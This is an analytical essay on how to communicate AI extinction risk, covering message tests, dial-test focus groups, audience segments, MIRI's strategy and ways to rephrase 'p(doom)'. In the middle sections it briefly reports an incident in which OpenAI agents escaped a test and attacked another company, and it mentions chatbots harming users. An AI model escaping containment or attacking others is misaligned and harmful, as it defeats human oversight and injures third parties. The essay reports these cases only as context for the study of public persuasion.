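The experiment would also have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers who asked for them only once, after the reading, would need about 5,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 points. They would need about 270 in each group to detect a difference of six points. Asking people before the reading as well would reduce both numbers, though it might encourage them to repeat their first answer.

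It is fairly easy to test whether a live event changes minds when more people want to hear the speaker than the hall can hold. The organisers could allot the seats by lottery and later send the same survey to everyone who entered. If the answers of those who got in and those who didn't differed by more than luck could explain, the difference would be the effect of the event, though the result would apply only to people who had wanted to come.

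## Which messages work with a broad audience?

In October 2025, researchers asked Americans to choose between short messages about AI. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and warnings about extinction did worst. In focus groups the following summer, a warning of catastrophe did much better once people had heard about a real incident. Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about how to respond to results like these. Some want to begin with the harms people already see, and others want to say plainly that AI may kill everyone.

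### Ranking the themes

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the October test with 1,063 people. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling reason, and which the least, to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

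This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from rating every message highly. A message's score is roughly the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. If a message appeared 100 times and people picked it as best 30 times and as worst 20 times, it would score +10.

Jobs had the highest average score. Children came next, and the three messages about them did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and people tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest average. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says that it came last in every group.

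These scores are relative. Each question has one winning message and one losing message, so the scores of the 18 messages balance out around zero. Some would score above zero and others below it whether all 18 were moving or all 18 were dull. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about existential risk are "ineffective", but their test can show only that people preferred the other messages.

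Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. A better message about extinction might have improved that theme's score too. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which describes research with 8,255 people, shows how much work can go into choosing what to test. The researchers listed the tasks a message had to accomplish, brainstormed metaphors, values and themes that might accomplish them, and consulted experts before testing anything.

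No one in the MaxDiff test had to sign a petition, either. Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, in which people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore rank first when people are asked which message would make them act, yet lead few of them to act.

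The middling result for weapons of mass destruction suggests people don't reject every warning of catastrophe. They may find it easier to imagine a person using AI to build a weapon than an AI killing everyone by itself. That would fit the Quinnipiac poll in which more people worried about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone.

### Two receptive groups

Trippenbach and colleagues also wanted to know which audiences to address, so they used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents saw 15 pairs of opposed statements and marked where their views fell between the two in each pair. The researchers used a statistical method to sort respondents into 20 groups with similar answers. They then looked for groups that were both worried about AI and habitually politically active, and focused on two.

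The first group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, has an estimated 20 million members across the five countries. They are well educated, use AI a lot and go to more protests than average. They are twice as likely as other people to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. The second group, the World Guardians, has an estimated 31 million members, who tend to be older, better off and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about AI's effect on society, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation, the highest share of any group.

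The researchers picked the Urbanites and the Guardians partly because they are politically active, so their activism is not a finding. The message test was a separate, US-only survey, so it doesn't show how either group would respond to any of the 18 messages. Jobs would be a natural subject for the Urbanites but might be a poor choice for the Guardians, because most of them don't expect to lose their own work and 57% worry about AI making decisions in war.

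### Does the order matter?

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a different kind of test. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, so that researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script that worked best with all of them had four parts:

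1. It began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
2. It then described the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company.
3. Next came future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. It ended with six rules that the government could adopt.

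In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing the same warning from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face story, which most participants had never heard. Many were horrified, and people on both sides now found the future dangers plausible.

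The six proposed rules were popular even with people who weren't worried about catastrophe. They would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, make companies report dangerous incidents, and require a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. They would also tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres. Conservatives accepted these specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals, including one woman who asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

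Campaigners who want these rules may therefore not have to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. Quinnipiac University found similarly broad agreement in September 2026, when 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But none of the six rules is nearly as strict as the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. Conservative men who feared that China would ignore any limits America set for itself came closest to supporting a halt. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

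The evidence that the Hugging Face story made the difference is weaker than Engagious suggests. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. The new script admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Nobody heard the old script in August for comparison. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. The researchers were looking for a story that would build support for regulation, so they had a reason to want this one to work.

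### Why the two tests differ

Trippenbach and colleagues compared the themes against each other, while Engagious combined them. A theme that isn't the most compelling message by itself can still work well as the third part of a longer story, after the listener has heard reasons to take it seriously.

The two tests also differed in timing. In October 2025, messages could not mention the Hugging Face incident, so those about existential risk had to rely on a danger people had never seen. By August 2026, they could describe a real event. If someone repeated the MaxDiff test now, messages about extinction might do better, especially after Jacob Coxon's warning.

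The results do consistently show that people respond to concrete events. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement on extinction and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure because they rise with news coverage, and most people who want a law never search for one.

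Nobody has randomly assigned people to hear about jobs first, extinction first, or extinction alone, and then checked what they did a month later. The case for a particular order therefore depends mostly on a few dial-test groups, in which people turn a dial to rate a message as they hear it. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talking about extinction distracts people from present harms, so campaigners needn't avoid the subject for that reason.

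### Who should give the warning?

Conservatives found warnings from AI executives less convincing than liberals did, but Engagious didn't establish why. One possible reason is that conservatives were more likely to suspect a sales pitch.

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute and asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents most often chose university researchers and international bodies, followed by researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, and this rose to 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so the people most worried about AI may be among the hardest to advise.

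People who say they trust professors may not change their minds when a professor speaks. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research going back to the 1940s which found that voters were influenced most by people in their own communities who followed politics closely. After publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI (2025) similarly had the impression that people were more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they already trusted. It said the book had won endorsements from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and it planned to spend more of 2026 helping others raise the alarm with their own audiences.

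For the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, pollsters showed voters statements by well-known people with strong views on AI, without saying who had made them. This separates the message from the messenger, but to measure how much the messenger matters, the pollsters would also have to show some voters the same statements with the names attached.

### Do people want the utopia?

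Technology companies' message that AI will make everyone healthier and richer did badly in the dial tests. Groups who heard Engagious's "techno-optimistic" script didn't believe its miraculous claims about longer lives, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for regulation, so its techno-optimistic script may have been weaker than one the industry would have written.

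Besides disbelief, another problem is that many Americans don't want the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports on a Blue Rose Research poll that asked just over 2,000 Americans about these futures. In the poll, 65% opposed a world without work and only 20% welcomed it. Majorities also wanted humans to make all major decisions (68%), opposed legal rights for AI (72%), and rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI (59%). Teslo calls this a rejection of "AI gone right".

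Yet most Americans like many of the benefits. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. For superhuman AI, 66% said the same about creating abundance, and 58% about ending disease, ageing and death. These answers don't contradict the Blue Rose poll, which was about who would be in charge, because people can want AI to cure diseases without wanting it to run the country.

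People may also doubt that they would share in the gains from AI. In an earlier survey by Blue Rose Research, 36% trusted leaders in government and technology who said that AI would create prosperity for everyone, and 56% did not. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* concludes from another Blue Rose survey, of 12,000 Americans, that people want these gains to be widely and equally shared. Someone who expects the owners of AI to keep the gains may take "a world without work" to mean unemployment.

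Campaigners could use Teslo's conclusion that if people who build AI think it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, they are asking the public to accept that risk for a future most people don't want. This is a strong reply to someone who justifies the risk by promising a life of leisure, but a weaker reply to someone who promises a cure for cancer. In the same poll, 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. Pressing the button requires no sacrifice, and some of those people might hesitate if it also ended the search for that cure.

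### The case for saying it plainly

In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI says it fears that ordinary politics would turn most laws meant to keep humanity alive into useless compromises. Friendly advisers had told MIRI to be more diplomatic and avoid seeming weird, but it refused for three reasons. It said that plenty of other organisations were already being diplomatic, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. It also thought that audiences were tired of political performance and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Finally, it believed that only the full message would persuade governments to do something as drastic as a shutdown.

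In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so they will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. This is plausible and comes from years of such conversations, but a confident speaker can also lose people by treating as obvious an idea that is new to them.

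MIRI's best evidence that its message works with a broad audience is that it has spread widely. Its book was a bestseller, and members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. But reviewers were divided, and MIRI is more likely to hear from politicians it has impressed than from those it has put off. In December 2025, MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which of its arguments worked.

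Plain warnings also make it easier for the industry to blame the people who give them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary language from doomers for the attack on Altman's home. Sacks probably overstates campaigners' influence, since many people dislike AI because they worry about their jobs and electricity bills.

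### The case for starting with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues also think that AI could kill everyone, but they would campaign on other issues first. Politicians respond to issues that voters care about, and few voters care much about AI itself. People do care about their work and their children, and a campaign could use those concerns to win laws that also reduce the larger danger. After a chatbot harms a child, for example, legislators might require companies to test their systems before release, pay for independent audits, accept legal liability and protect whistleblowers. All of these measures would also help against a system that might escape human control.

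They take environmentalism as their model, in which separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy eventually became a single cause. They admit that worries about AI might not combine in this way. Politicians could respond to a child's death with age limits for chatbots and consider the problem solved.

MIRI and Trippenbach's team disagree partly because they have different policies in mind. If testing and audits would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, it makes sense to take the easiest route to them. But if prevention requires a worldwide halt, getting the public to demand age limits hardly brings that closer. The two groups also have different audiences, and each could be right about its own. MIRI mainly addresses policymakers and their advisers, some of whom have time for a long argument, while Trippenbach and colleagues are thinking of people who may give a message ten seconds.

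### Is it a bait and switch?

A campaigner who talks about jobs to recruit people against superintelligence may seem to be using a bait and switch. Suppose a translator joins a campaign because she is losing clients to AI. She would have good reason to feel used if she discovered six months later that its leaders care little about translators and want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which would not affect the software her clients now use instead.

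Appealing to worries about job losses may not win support for measures that make AI safer. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 survey, 54% said that the government should respond to job losses from AI by creating well-paid jobs, and another 17% preferred direct payments. Neither policy would make a dangerous AI safer. Because so much investment depends on AI, a sudden halt could also cause a recession, and people who supported the halt to protect their jobs might then turn against it.

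But it isn't deceptive to start with one concern and then explain the others. Engagious's script moves from jobs to catastrophe within a single presentation, so by the end the listener knows what the speaker is worried about. The objection does apply to campaigners who keep their main reason to themselves, or who claim to care about a harm because it tested well. They could check by asking whether they would mind their supporters reading the strategy memo.

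Honest campaigners also have to be careful with the Hugging Face story. It persuades people because it happened, but leaving out that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards would make the agents seem harder to control than they were. Test audiences who rate a message by turning dials can't tell researchers which details are missing from it.

### What happens when a forecast fails?

Overstating a risk can attract attention at first but reduce trust later, when forecasts fail. Suppose a listener thinks a campaigner is equally likely to be reliable or alarmist, and that a reliable person's forecasts fail 20% of the time and an alarmist's 80%. After one failed forecast, the listener should think there is a 20% chance that the campaigner is reliable, and after two, about 6%. The listener will then pay little attention to the next warning, even if it is correct.

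Campaigners who talk about jobs can make this mistake as easily as those who talk about extinction. In a test of political messages, Blue Rose Research used a script that began, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs," without citing a source. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) says that mainstream economists expect nothing like this, and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation" because it measured how well such scripts moved voters towards the Democrats. ITIF is a long-standing opponent of alarm about technology, but its complaint is fair, because a script could do well in the test by using a false number. If most Americans still have jobs in 2031, people who believed the script may be slower to believe a better-founded warning about work.

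MIRI denies that it exaggerates. In its book, Yudkowsky and Soares write of their claim that everyone will die, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." This makes them honest, but listeners who later decide they were wrong may not care. The claim is somewhat hard to prove wrong, because they predict what will happen if someone builds superintelligence without predicting when anyone will.

That protection has a drawback, which commenters on MIRI's strategy debated. One complained that MIRI rarely predicts anything that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody can check its theory in time. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. A third pointed out that anyone who predicts the climate in 2100 should also be able to say something about 2040. Campaigners can earn trust by making modest forecasts about the next year or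 two, such as what AI agents will be able to do, and admitting when they are wrong.

### Rewriting "p(doom) is 10%"

Axios describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that is foreign to most people. The sentence "p(doom) is 10%" is a good example, because it doesn't say who thinks so, what would happen or when. Before translating it, a speaker has to find out. If the figure is Evan Hubinger's from September 2026, a version for a general audience could be:

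> Evan Hubinger leads a safety research team at Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. In September 2026 he said there was more than a one-in-ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. This is his personal judgement, because nobody can measure the risk, and other experts think it is much lower or much higher. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superhuman AI do what its makers intend. You can ask your representative in Congress to require independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems. Tests could find some problems in time to fix them, but they would not remove the danger.

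The wording would have to change for anyone else's estimate. Dario Amodei's 25%, for instance, was not specifically about extinction, so it would be wrong to say he sees a one-in-four chance of everyone dying. It would also be wrong to say Hubinger thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, because he said "over 10%" and gave no upper limit.

A comparison with an unsafe aircraft, like the one Axios made, can help people grasp the size of the risk. But an aircraft manufacturer can estimate the chance of a crash from tests and millions of past flights, and no such records exist for superintelligence. Anyone using the comparison should explain this difference, or listeners will think the 10% estimate is much more exact than it is.

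The advice at the end of a message gives a frightened listener something to do, but the speaker has to believe in it. Someone who thinks only a worldwide halt would prevent extinction should ask for a halt, even if independent tests are more popular.

The full version takes most of a minute to read aloud, too long for a headline or a television clip. A shorter version, "Anthropic safety researcher sees over 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036", still includes who made the estimate, what it is an estimate of and the date. It leaves out the disagreement among experts and anything the listener could do, so the next two sentences should cover those.
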